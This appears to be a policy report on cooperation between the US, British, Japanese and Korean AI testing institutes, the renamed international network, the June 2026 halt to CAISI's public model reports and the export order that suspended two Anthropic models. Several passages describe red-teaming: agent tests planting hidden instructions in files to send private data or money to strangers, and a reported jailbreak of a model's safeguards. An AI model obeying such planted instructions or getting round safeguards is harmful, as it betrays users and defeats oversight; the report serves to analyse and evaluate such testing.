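Washington clearly used the technology deal to bargain over trade, and the deal included the institutes' partnership. But the pause was a poor way to withhold safety findings, because the deal's memorandum had never promised Britain any. The 2024 memorandum and UK AISI's agreements with the companies were separate from the deal. To use test results as leverage, American officials would have had to stop the institutes' work itself or get the companies to close British access. No report of the pause describes either step. A 2026 request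 to keep new models from British testers threatened that access much more directly.

A pause could have stopped the staff exchanges more easily than the other parts of the institutes' clause, because exchanges need approval, funding and a start date. Neither government has announced an exchange under the deal.

The trade condition may still matter later. Britain accepted a text that makes the institutes' partnership depend on progress on tariffs, so American negotiators could cite it if they wanted to hold the partnership back. British negotiators could reply that the 2024 memorandum has no such condition, but that memorandum was also only a statement of intentions.

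### What Japan and South Korea obtained

On paper Japan's position was more secure than Britain's. Its agreement took effect at once and did not depend on a trade deal. South Korea's also moved ahead while the British one was stalled. On 19 February 2026, at the AI summit in New Delhi, its science minister and Michael Kratsios agreed to set up a working group to carry it out, Asia Business Daily (2026) reported. In practice Britain still had far more information about American models:

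| | Britain | Japan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 18 September 2025 | 28 October 2025 | 29 October 2025 |
| Subjects for the institutes | Metrology, standards, the most advanced capabilities | Metrology, standards, advanced models and their applications | Metrology and standards |
| Staff exchange between institutes | Yes | No | Only general scientific exchanges reported |
| Progress by autumn 2026 | Paused in December 2025, partly revived | In effect since signature | Working group agreed in February 2026 |
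| Published evaluations with CAISI since June 2025 | Kimi K3 | None | None |

The difference goes back to 2023 and 2024, when Britain built a large testing institute and persuaded developers to give it access. None of the three agreements would have given Japan or South Korea the same access. Neither country's institute appears in the companies' accounts of the 2025 tests, and no published document shows CAISI sharing findings on an American model with either institute before the model's release. CAISI may have done so privately, but the agreements give it no reason to.

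Both countries have also dealt with OpenAI directly. In June 2026 South Korea's institute became the fourth national institute to sign a memorandum with the company, after those of the United States, Britain and Japan, according to Digital Today. The two sides agreed to share evaluation methods and benchmarks for high-risk fields, and to exchange technical information for tests that reflect Korean language and society.

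## The international network of institutes and its new name

Japan and South Korea have a second link to the US institute through the Network. When ten governments launched it in November 2024, they planned to share test results as well as methods. Thirteen months later they gave it a new name, a new coordinator and a narrower purpose, and the announcement did not mention sharing results.

### The founding in San Francisco

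The US Departments of Commerce and State hosted the network's first meeting on 20 and 21 November 2024. The members were, and still are, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The US institute became the first chair, according to NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International Network*. The meeting covered AI-generated content, model testing and risk assessment. Most of the money went to research on AI-generated content, for which governments and foundations committed more than $11 million. The members also agreed on six general qualities for risk assessment, such as transparency and reproducibility.

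The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission statement* (2024) sets out the members' aims. They wanted "a common technical understanding of AI safety risks and mitigations" and chose four areas of work: research, testing, guidance on matters such as interpreting tests, and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development. Under testing, they mentioned joint exercises and "sharing results from domestic evaluations". The clause on sharing results was the most valuable one for an ally without its own access to unreleased models. The US institute examined OpenAI's o1 that autumn, and a Japanese or Canadian official could have cited the clause to ask what the institute had found.

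The clause was weak, though. The members wrote only that their work "may include" such sharing, and they qualified their plans in all four areas with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate".

### Britain drops "safety" from its institute's name

Britain renamed its institute almost four months before the United States did. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* lists the institute's concerns as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech, and would set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office.

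Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change" and that its new focus would protect Britain's citizens "and those of our allies". Ten days later, in a statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), he promised that the institute's research "will be shared with our allies". So the British government narrowed the risks the institute would study but kept its purpose of finding serious risks and telling other governments about them. Lutnick's statement on the US institute that June contained no such promise.

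### The new name and the new aims

CAISI hosted the Network's members in San Diego in early December 2025, alongside a large AI research conference. The Network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. Hersey and Yoo (2025) reported the changes on 8 December in *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name*, and the British government confirmed them the next day. Its announcement does not mention the American chair or explain why the role passed to Britain.

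The table compares the mission statement with the announcement, the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

| Subject | November 2024 | December 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing methods | "Common best practices" for testing advanced AI | Help for countries to "align on best practices" | Kept as the main task |
| Common understanding | Of safety risks and ways to reduce them | Of how to measure "the capabilities of advanced AI" | Reworded, with capabilities in place of risks |
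| Results of members' own tests | To share, as appropriate | Not mentioned | Dropped |
| Joint exercises | Possible | Not mentioned | Dropped |
| Interpretation of tests | Shared approaches, where appropriate | Not mentioned | Dropped |
| Countries outside the Network | Active engagement, with shared information and tools | A "global" approach to evaluation | Weakened |
| Reason for the work | To reduce harm and spread the benefits of AI | To build public trust so that more people adopt AI | Reworded |

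In the announcement, the word "safety" appears only in the Network's old name, and "risk" does not appear at all. The announcement is a short press release, so some of the omissions may be due to length. It also does not withdraw the mission statement, so a member could still cite it. But when NIST and UK AISI described the Network's purpose in 2026, both used the same narrow phrase, "strengthening the science that underpins AI evaluation".

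### What the members do together

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) counts three published joint exercises. All three predate the name change.

| Published | Subject | Led by | American part |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Mathematics, reading and languages | United States, Britain, Singapore | Led the exercise and ran tests |
| February 2025 | Whether models follow safety rules in different languages | Singapore, Japan, Britain | Not among the listed participants |
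| July 2025 | Fraud, data leaks and hacking by AI agents | Singapore, Britain | Not among the listed participants |

In the first exercise, three institutes gave the same school mathematics problems to Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta that anyone could download. The American team scored it at 96.4 per cent and the Singaporean team at 89.9. The teams then compared their code and the model's answers. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) attributes the gap to how their software read the answers and how long it allowed them to be. After the Singaporean team corrected this, its score rose to 96.2. Without such checks, a government comparing a Singaporean score for one model with an American score for another could mistake a difference caused by software settings for a real difference between the models.

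The third exercise was much larger and tested agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists participants from every member except the United States.

Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Its team took most of the tasks from public benchmarks, and Kenya's institute wrote ten new ones on fraud. Some tasks asked the agent directly to do something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were innocent, but the agent had to read a file with a hidden instruction to send private data or money to a stranger. The members translated the 156 tasks and the agents' simulated tools from English into eight other languages, including French, Kiswahili and Telugu. Singapore then ran two models on the tasks and sent the transcripts to the other institutes, whose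 annotators marked each attempt as safe or unsafe. Two other models marked the same attempts.

Averaged across languages, the larger model behaved safely in about 46 per cent of tasks and the smaller one in about 23 per cent. The marking models' marks differed from the human markers' in 15 to 41 per cent of cases, depending on the model and language, and were usually more lenient. An institute that relied on automated marking alone would therefore tend to overestimate an agent's safety.

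Britain led the hacking tests, in which UK AISI, the EU's AI Office and Australian testers ran two open models on two public sets of challenges, changing one setting at a time. The choice of challenge set affected the success rate most, while removing one of the agent's tools made no significant difference. Repeating each challenge more than five times did little to make the results more certain. This finding would be useful to an institute that gets a model for only a few days.

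The members did not learn equally from this work. Adan and colleagues found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models, and found no record of Kenya running one. Kenyan researchers translated, marked and wrote tasks, which gave them less practice in setting up and repeating a test.

The exercises also revealed little about particular products. Seah and colleagues call the models "Model A" to "Model F" and say that test results were not the main focus. The participants knew which models they were using, but an outside official cannot tell whether the 46 per cent figure is for an American company's product.

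The result of a test on an unreleased model can be more urgent for an ally than advice on testing methods. Suppose UK AISI discovered, three weeks before release, that a new American model could break into a bank's network without help. If it told Canada, Canadian banks could strengthen their defences before the release. Advice on how many times to repeat each hacking challenge would help Canadian testers measure the danger themselves, but only once they could buy access to the model. The Network's exercises provided advice of this kind, and no public record shows the Network passing on a result like the one in this example.

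### The guidance of 2026

In February 2026 the members published what they had agreed in San Diego. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points, including that evaluators should decide what a test is for before running it and describe their methods well enough for others to repeat it. The members had not settled how much to disclose when the details might help someone reproduce a dangerous capability.

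They met again in Seoul in July, by which time they had completed their first full guidance document, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) (NAAIMES is an abbreviation of the Network's new name). They wrote it for third-party evaluators, the outside testers who assess models for businesses and governments. It takes the reader through a test in order:

- The evaluator defines exactly what to measure, such as the ability to answer graduate-level science questions.
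- It chooses an existing benchmark and checks that the questions are neither too easy nor likely to have been in the model's training data.
- It tries different prompts and settings, because a poor prompt can hide something the model is able to do.
- It runs the test, keeps records and looks for faults in the code. If software marks the answers, people should mark a sample of them too.

The guidance is sound advice for a new testing body, but it does not cover how to interpret the results, which was one of the Network's aims in 2024. It also leaves out tests of safeguards, tests of agents, and studies of how much a model helps people carry out a task. UK AISI and CAISI had been testing safeguards and agents with OpenAI in 2025, and governments need such tests to judge whether a frontier model is dangerous. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in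 AI measurement* (2026), the members planned to give particular attention to agents in their next guidance.

Members also wrote separate posts on the questions left open in February. Canada's institute argued for openness about a test's purpose and methods, but advised evaluators to withhold sensitive material on weapons and hacking, and anything that would help people get past safeguards. Testers who follow this advice need a confidential way to tell allied governments what they have left out, which neither the mission statement nor the December announcement provides.

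### Whether the narrower purpose helped

The argument for the change is that it kept the United States in a network that still does useful work. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (February 2026) gives this view some support. NIST justified CAISI's participation by citing Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan, and said that CAISI wanted AI practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". Since Lutnick's instructions covered standards but not cooperation with allies, American officials could defend a network on measurement more easily than one on safety.

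The other members also benefited from American work. They based much of the July guidance on a NIST draft about automated tests. Even the 2025 hacking tests, which the United States did not join, used software that CAISI had published.

It is unclear whether the United States would have left the Network over its old name. The Australian Department of Industry lists the United States among those at the Network's meeting in Vancouver in July 2025, a month after Lutnick's statement and five months before the name changed. No official has said publicly that the United States would have left.

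American testers also stopped joining the exercises before either the US institute or the Network changed its name. The Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) dates from 10 February 2025, three weeks after President Trump took office, and does not list the United States among the participants in the second exercise. The exercise's own report, *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (2026), does not list it either. There is no public explanation for the absence. The Americans have not returned to joint testing under the Network's new name, since the Network has published no exercise after July 2025.

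*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) goes too far in describing this as an American withdrawal from joint testing "commitments" and in calling the Network's coordinating function "increasingly nominal". The members had never committed themselves to joint tests, and they have since agreed on common guidance. American involvement after San Diego is harder to judge. NIST said that CAISI would continue the discussions, including at the AI summit in India that February. UK AISI's account of the Seoul meeting names the United States as a member but does not record which members attended. The posts it lists came from Singapore, Canada and France. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from ISED, the Canadian ministry that published its institute's post, adds one from the EU's AI Office but none from CAISI.

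Critics of the change can argue, with support from the texts, that it removed the purpose that justified sharing warnings. A member government can more easily justify sharing a dangerous finding with a network on safety risks than with one on measurement. Dropping the word "safety" did not have to remove that purpose, because Britain had dropped it too and still promised to share research on serious risks with allies.

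The members probably lost little at first, because there is no sign that the Network had ever passed on a warning about an unreleased model. But they did lose an argument for requesting such warnings. That loss mattered more after June 2026, when the White House reportedly stopped the US institute's public reports on American models. The Network met in Seoul the following month, and UK AISI's account of the meeting does not mention findings on any particular model. That October, Britain and Canada agreed to exchange information regularly on frontier capabilities and emerging risks through a partnership of their own, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026).

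## The June 2026 halt to public model reports

Public reports are the only information channel open to every ally. By May 2026 CAISI had used them mostly for guidance on testing and for evaluations of Chinese models. The guidance included *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which invited comments on a draft about automated tests until 31 March 2026. The evaluations covered several DeepSeek models in September 2025, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking in November and DeepSeek V4 Pro in spring 2026. CAISI judged Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release.

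CAISI had published no such evaluation of an unreleased American model. The only pre-deployment test on NIST's list of the institute's news is the 2024 test of OpenAI's o1, and NIST's short notice about the 2025 work with OpenAI and Anthropic gave no scores. Foreign officials had to look for American results in what the companies chose to publish or in the comparison columns of reports on Chinese models.

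### The DeepSeek V4 Pro evaluation

CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and published the results on 1 May. It ran the model on nine benchmarks covering hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and compared it with three American models already on the market (CAISI, 2026). The table gives some of the results, as percentages except in the last row.

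| Test | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult hacking challenges | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 (estimate) |
| Rewriting programs in another language | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
| Abstract puzzles | 79 | 63 | No result | 46 |
| Graduate-level science questions | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
| Overall score | 1260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

The overall score comes from a method that psychologists developed for exams. Each model has an ability θ and each task has a difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when ability matches difficulty. CAISI found the abilities that best fitted the results, giving the five fields equal weight. On its scale, every 200 points triple the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5, which scored 460 points above DeepSeek V4 Pro, had odds more than twelve times as high.

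CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, was about eight months behind the American frontier and performed much like GPT-5. By DeepSeek's own figures, it was roughly level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. The difference came from tests that DeepSeek had not reported, two of which used non-public tasks. CAISI had committed to its set of tests before seeing any results. It also found the model cheaper to run than GPT-5.4 mini on five of the seven benchmarks where it compared costs.

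A foreign official could learn a fair amount from the American columns. GPT-5.5 solved 71 per cent of the hacking challenges and Opus 4.6, released in February, only 46 per cent, so a bank regulator in Ottawa or Seoul had reason to expect more capable attackers. An ally could also have obtained much of this information by buying access to the models and running the public benchmarks. Only CAISI could produce the scores for rewriting programs, because it had built that test and kept the tasks private. None of the nine benchmarks measured how much a model could help with biological weapons or how strong its safeguards were.

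### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", on 2 June 2026. It directs the Treasury secretary and the heads of the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to "develop and maintain a classified benchmarking process" for the hacking abilities of advanced models, in the words quoted by Budd (2026). CAISI is not one of the three. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes how the review is meant to work:

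- The agencies set a classified threshold for hacking ability.
- The director of the NSA decides whether a model meets it and is therefore a "covered frontier model".
- The government asks the developer, if it takes part, for access to the model for up to 30 days.
- The developer then releases the model to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

Participation is voluntary. Gizmodo, summarising the Wall Street Journal, reported that the 30 days come before a model's wider release and that an earlier draft had allowed 90. The Federation says they come before the release to trusted partners. If so, the government may see a model well over a month before the public does. Thirty days would be enough for UK AISI's lightest round of tests and perhaps for its deepest.

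The Federation's main criticism concerns the NSA, whose director both sets the standard and judges whether a model meets it. Nobody outside has the access and expertise to catch a mistake. The Federation proposed that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors and leave the final decision to the agencies. It argued that the extra time and cost would be manageable because these centres already have defence contracts and secure facilities.

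Allied governments have even less access to the process than American outsiders. They do not know what the threshold is, which models have met it or what the tests are. Budd's summary of the order mentions sharing assessments with developers and researchers, but not with allies. The NSA could still pass findings to its long-standing intelligence partners. Japan, South Korea and France, which are outside that group, would need separate arrangements.

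Allies also cannot tell who could become a trusted partner, because there are no public criteria for choosing them. A Japanese electricity company, for example, does not know whether it could get early access to a model that might be used to attack its network. The Federation proposed that NIST publish criteria in consultation with the two security agencies, but its aim was American accountability.

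### The instruction to stop publishing

On 9 June, a week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews. According to Gizmodo's summary, one of those officials was Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. The Journal relied on unnamed sources, and the instruction is not public. Liz Huston, a White House spokeswoman, neither confirmed nor denied it, telling the newspaper that carrying out the president's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort".

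The sources attributed the halt to officials' growing worry that advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced that April, as the first model able to build sophisticated attacks on software from start to finish by itself. Anthropic at first gave it only to selected organisations so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar. Those organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. Anthropic released a public version with extra safeguards in the week of the Journal's report, and an export order against foreign use of two Anthropic models was issued the same month.

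The reported instruction applied only to publication. CAISI could continue testing models internally and working with other agencies, and no reported restriction prevented it from sharing findings privately with UK AISI. The pause was to last while the administration implemented the executive order, but nobody gave an end date.

The halt took little from allies at first, because CAISI had not been publishing reports on unreleased American models. The larger loss was the reports it might have written. After the May agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, a Canadian or Korean official could have hoped for reports like those published in 2024 on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, but covering more companies.

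### Secrecy and its critics

Secrecy is easiest to defend before a model's release. Suppose CAISI's testers found that an unreleased model could take over a widely used web browser. A report that explained how would help attackers until the browser's maker fixed the flaw. A hostile state might use even a bare score to decide which company's computers to break into. Budd opposed the halt but accepted that adversaries might steal American technology. Detailed biology findings could be dangerous for longer, because a software update can't protect people from a pathogen.

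The tests themselves are also worth keeping secret, as UK AISI had argued in 2024. DeepSeek V4 Pro looked much better on the tests its maker had reported results for than on the rest of CAISI's tests. But CAISI had kept some tasks private and still published the scores. It could do the same with American models after their release, leaving out any detail that would help an attacker.

Keeping scores secret was also unlikely to hide much from attackers. Anthropic had advertised Mythos Preview's hacking ability two months before the reported halt, and attackers choosing a model could read the announcement. Allied governments could read it too, but they also needed an assessment from someone other than Anthropic. Withholding all reports therefore hurt allied governments more than it hurt attackers, at least once a model was public.

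Most of the public objections concerned American interests. In his letter of 26 June, Senator Ted Budd asked Cairncross and Kratsios to let the NSA and CAISI work together and to allow publication "to the extent possible", which left room to withhold dangerous findings. His office's press release, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), was blunter, as its title shows. In both texts, Budd argued from American competitiveness and did not mention allied governments.

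Some administration officials also had doubts, thinking the executive order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, according to Gizmodo. OpenAI had called for a stronger CAISI the week before the Journal's report. In August, Congress began asking why the institute had stopped publishing reports on how safely certain AI systems performed, according to a November Associated Press article published by ABC News. By then lawmakers were attacking the administration's AI strategy more generally as "ad-hoc", according to *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026), an article on secret safety measures that the White House was discussing with companies.

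### The unreleased testing framework

The executive order called for a framework under which companies would give the government early access to their models. CBS News (2026) reported that the White House finalised the framework in August but had not released it by 10 September. A month later, the Federation of American Scientists still described the assessment of models and the choice of trusted partners as internal government processes.

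Without seeing the framework, an ally cannot know what a developer agrees to when it joins, or whether the developer may share the same model with a foreign institute during the 30-day review. This matters to UK AISI because it tests many of the same models under its own voluntary agreements. A ban on sharing models during the review would shorten British testing or push it past the release date. The framework may contain no such ban, but the British government would have to ask Washington or the companies to find out.

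If officials wanted the halt to last only until they had implemented the order, August, when that work was complete, was an obvious time to end it. No report on an unreleased American model followed. Reuters reported in October that CAISI had a role in the framework, so its testers may have had new findings by then, but the public had no way to tell.

### What appeared after June

In November the Associated Press wrote that the institute "has stopped publishing its research". Taken literally, this is wrong. NIST's list includes five publications by the institute since the reported halt:

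| Date in 2026 | Publication | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| 17 July | Assessment of GLM-5.2 | About level with GPT-5.2 overall and with Opus 4.6 at hacking |
| 23 July | Assessment of Kimi K3, with UK AISI | Better at hacking than GLM-5.2, well behind the leading American models |
| 17 September | Assessment of GLM-5.3 | The most capable open-weight model at hacking |
| After 29 September | Practices for incidents during the training and testing of AI | Guidance on preparing and responding |
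| After 29 September | Draft on evaluating "uplift" | Guidance on measuring how much a model helps people do a task, open for comment until 22 February 2027 |

The two guidance documents use the name CAISSI, which the institute received on 29 September. They may have appeared before or after the Associated Press article, but the three assessments certainly came before it. The article later refers to reports on how safely "certain AI systems" performed, which is more accurate if those systems are American.

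So guidance and evaluations of Chinese models continued, while no separate reports on American models appeared. It is less clear that anything "resumed", because only eleven weeks passed between the evaluations of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, a shorter gap than that between Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI (2026) finished the GLM-5.2 assessment on 8 July and released it nine days later. The instruction may never have covered Chinese models, or officials may have made an exception for them. Budd had praised the Chinese reports three weeks before the first new one came out, but no official has linked its release to the letter.

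It is even harder to tell whether the halt on American reports is still in force. CAISI had published none on an unreleased model in the year before June, so a lack of them since then would not show whether the instruction still applies. Only a new report, or a statement from the White House or the Commerce Department, could settle the question.

Yet the July report on GLM-5.2 gave allies more about American models than the May report on DeepSeek had. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) names Mythos Preview, one of the models whose dangers had reportedly prompted the halt, and gives its scores next to those of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 (in per cent):

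| Test | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building attacks from known browser flaws | 21.4 | 57.2 | 38.1 | 40.7 |
| Difficult hacking challenges | 39.3 | 65.6 | 48.4 | 70.5 |
| Rewriting programs in another language | 41.7 | 80.1 | 60.7 | 78.0 |

The test in the first row, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. The model has to turn each flaw into the most powerful attack it can and earns points for each stage it reaches, from crashing the program to running its own code. Mythos Preview was well ahead of GPT-5.5 on this test but slightly behind it on the hacking challenges. An ally that had seen only the challenge scores would have underrated Mythos Preview.

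For these tests, CAISI used versions of the American models with the outer safeguards, such as filters, switched off but the training to refuse still in place. Ordinary customers cannot buy these versions, so a government without special access could not have produced the same figures. The figures were of limited use as a warning because they appeared three months after Anthropic announced the model.

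CAISI also tested the safeguards on the versions of the models that customers use. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, and it was easier to hijack when used as an agent. These results make American companies look good, but the hacking scores do not, so a wish to shield those companies from foreign rules is a poor explanation for the report. CAISI also published the figures for Mythos Preview less than six weeks after the Journal reported the halt, which is hard to reconcile with a strict policy of secrecy about dangerous hacking abilities.

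The Kimi K3 assessment disclosed less, since its text did not name the leading American models. NIST reported that four publicly released closed models had completed the full attack on a simulated company network, the best of them in seven of ten attempts. Kimi K3 did so in one of ten. A foreign reader could learn that several models on the market were able to break into a small, weakly defended network, but not which companies to question about it.

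Allies had their own results on the Chinese models. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 was only about as good at longer attacks as Opus 4.5, which is three months older than Opus 4.6. Japan's AI Safety Institute published an evaluation of GLM-5.3 on 30 October and found the model more than twice as capable as its predecessor at writing attack code, according to the Japanese news report *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (日本時事新聞, 2026). The testers needed only the model's public weights, but they would have needed Anthropic's cooperation to run the same test on Mythos Preview with its filters off.

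## The June 2026 order against foreign use of two Anthropic models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, the day the Wall Street Journal reported the halt to CAISI's public reports. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered the company to stop every foreign national from using either model. Allied governments could already read less about American models because of the halt, and the order also kept them from using two of the most capable ones.

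### From release to withdrawal

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic sold Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, to the public. It gave Mythos 5, which had fewer, only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that use its models to find and fix software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government, UK AISI and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before the launch without finding a universal jailbreak.

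*US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that on 10 June a well-known figure claimed on X to have defeated Fable's safety controls. Researchers at Amazon had also found a way past them. *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* (The Next Web, 2026) says Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told senior officials what the researchers had found.

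The order, a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June and took effect immediately. It covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, so blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, and Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time. The company therefore switched both models off for everyone.

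| Date in 2026 | Event | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models | The public | Some Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Commerce Department issues the order | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | A second letter exempts "trusted partners" | No customers | Approved US organisations |
| 30 June | Commerce Department lifts the controls | No customers | Approved US organisations |
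| 1 July | Anthropic restores public access | The public | Approved US organisations, with other partners waiting |

During the suspension, Anthropic trained a new filter to stop the technique Amazon had reported. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) puts the filter's success rate at over 99 per cent, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests than before.

Mythos 5 returned more slowly. The department had lifted the controls on both models, but Anthropic wrote on 30 June that it was still coordinating with the government to expand access to its other American and international partners. Foreign organisations were therefore waiting for Washington's agreement after the order had stopped applying. This is conditional access, which lasts only while the US government permits it or does not object.

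### How an export control can reach a chatbot

Export controls usually stop a company from sending a listed product or design abroad without a licence. Anthropic's customers used Fable 5 over the internet and never held a copy of the model, but the Commerce Department treated this remote use as a release of controlled technology, and so as an export.

The order could include foreigners in the United States because of the older idea of a "deemed export". If an American company shows controlled technology to a foreign engineer in California, the engineer can take the knowledge home, so the rules treat the disclosure as an export to the engineer's country. Under the order, a Canadian using Fable 5 in Boston needed the same permission as one in Ottawa, and so did Anthropic's foreign employees.

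The legal basis was open to challenge. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, identifies two grounds in the letter: a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a rule for items that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The firm thought the models' hacking abilities gave some factual basis for the second, but it found no precedent for using these grounds against every foreign person.

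In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department had advised companies that remote access to software in the cloud was not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to bring remote access under the controls, which suggests that many of its members thought the department lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. The department withdrew the controls, but that did not settle whether it could send a similar letter to another developer.

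Under the order's licensing mechanism, as Mayer Brown describes it, the department did not have to treat Britain like China. It could have granted a licence to the British government, or to UK AISI alone.

### The two accounts of the cause

Duncan (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions* that the government gave no official public explanation in the first week. A published copy of the letter referred to the danger of a foreign military or spy agency obtaining the technology. The administration's complaint about the company came from an unnamed senior official, who said Anthropic's "recklessness" in dealing with the vulnerabilities had damaged the government's trust, according to Lawrence (2026) in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. The complaint concerned both the reported weakness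 and the company's response to it.

Anthropic replied that the letter contained no specific details of the security concern and that officials had provided only verbal evidence. The company understood that the technique involved asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. It thought such a narrow weakness did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It argued that no company could release a new frontier model if held to the same standard.

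Both accounts could be true. Officials may have raised the weakness with Anthropic, disliked the response and then sent a letter without details. Anthropic has published much more technical evidence than the government. It found that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models Anthropic tried could do the same. But Anthropic chose and ran these tests itself, and it had a strong interest in the result.

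CAISI could have given a more independent view. Anthropic reported that CAISI researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI has not published the tests, so allied officials who wanted to know whether Fable 5 was safe to use again had only Anthropic's description of the American government's findings.

City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* relayed reports that officials wanted Anthropic to withdraw the models altogether while they assessed the danger, and had not set out to target Britain or Europe. If that is right, the ban on foreign users was a way to bring about a general recall, and its effect on allies was incidental.

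An earlier episode suggests that foreign access itself also worried officials. In the weeks before the order, they had grown concerned about a South Korean telecommunications company to which Anthropic had given Mythos. Duncan recounts that they considered export controls but held off when Anthropic revoked the company's access. An organisation in an allied country thus lost access to an American model without a formal order.

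### Britain's request for an exemption

No ally had an exemption, and the British government spent the weekend after the order asking the White House for one. A source close to President Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of that, The Next Web reported. Another official called an exemption for any country, even a G7 member, "completely illogical", according to the New York Post article *Trump officials won’t let G7 access Anthropic’s most advanced AI models* (2026). That answer makes sense if the aim was to take the models off the market, since a British exemption would have made them partly available again.

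Officials had also indicated that they were more likely to relax the controls for the whole world than for selected allies. They relaxed the controls on Fable 5 worldwide, but relaxed those on Mythos 5 for American organisations first. The letter of 26 June exempted certain trusted partners, and Anthropic described those it could now supply as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The exemption covered the foreign employees of these organisations and of Anthropic. A British engineer could therefore use Mythos 5 at an approved American power company but not at a power company in Britain.

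Allied governments mostly objected to the loss of a tool and to their dependence on American suppliers:

- Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said the most advanced AI had been "cut off for everyone in Britain" and called for more sovereign capability, according to City AM.
- The European Commission said that export controls "should not be discriminatory", as Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026) reported.
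- Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared the shutdown to the 2008 financial crisis and warned of the risk of relying on one provider.
- Singapore's digital ministry, in MDDI (2026), told Parliament that export controls and geopolitics would continue to shape access. It planned to use several providers, and said that capable models were already available for most purposes.

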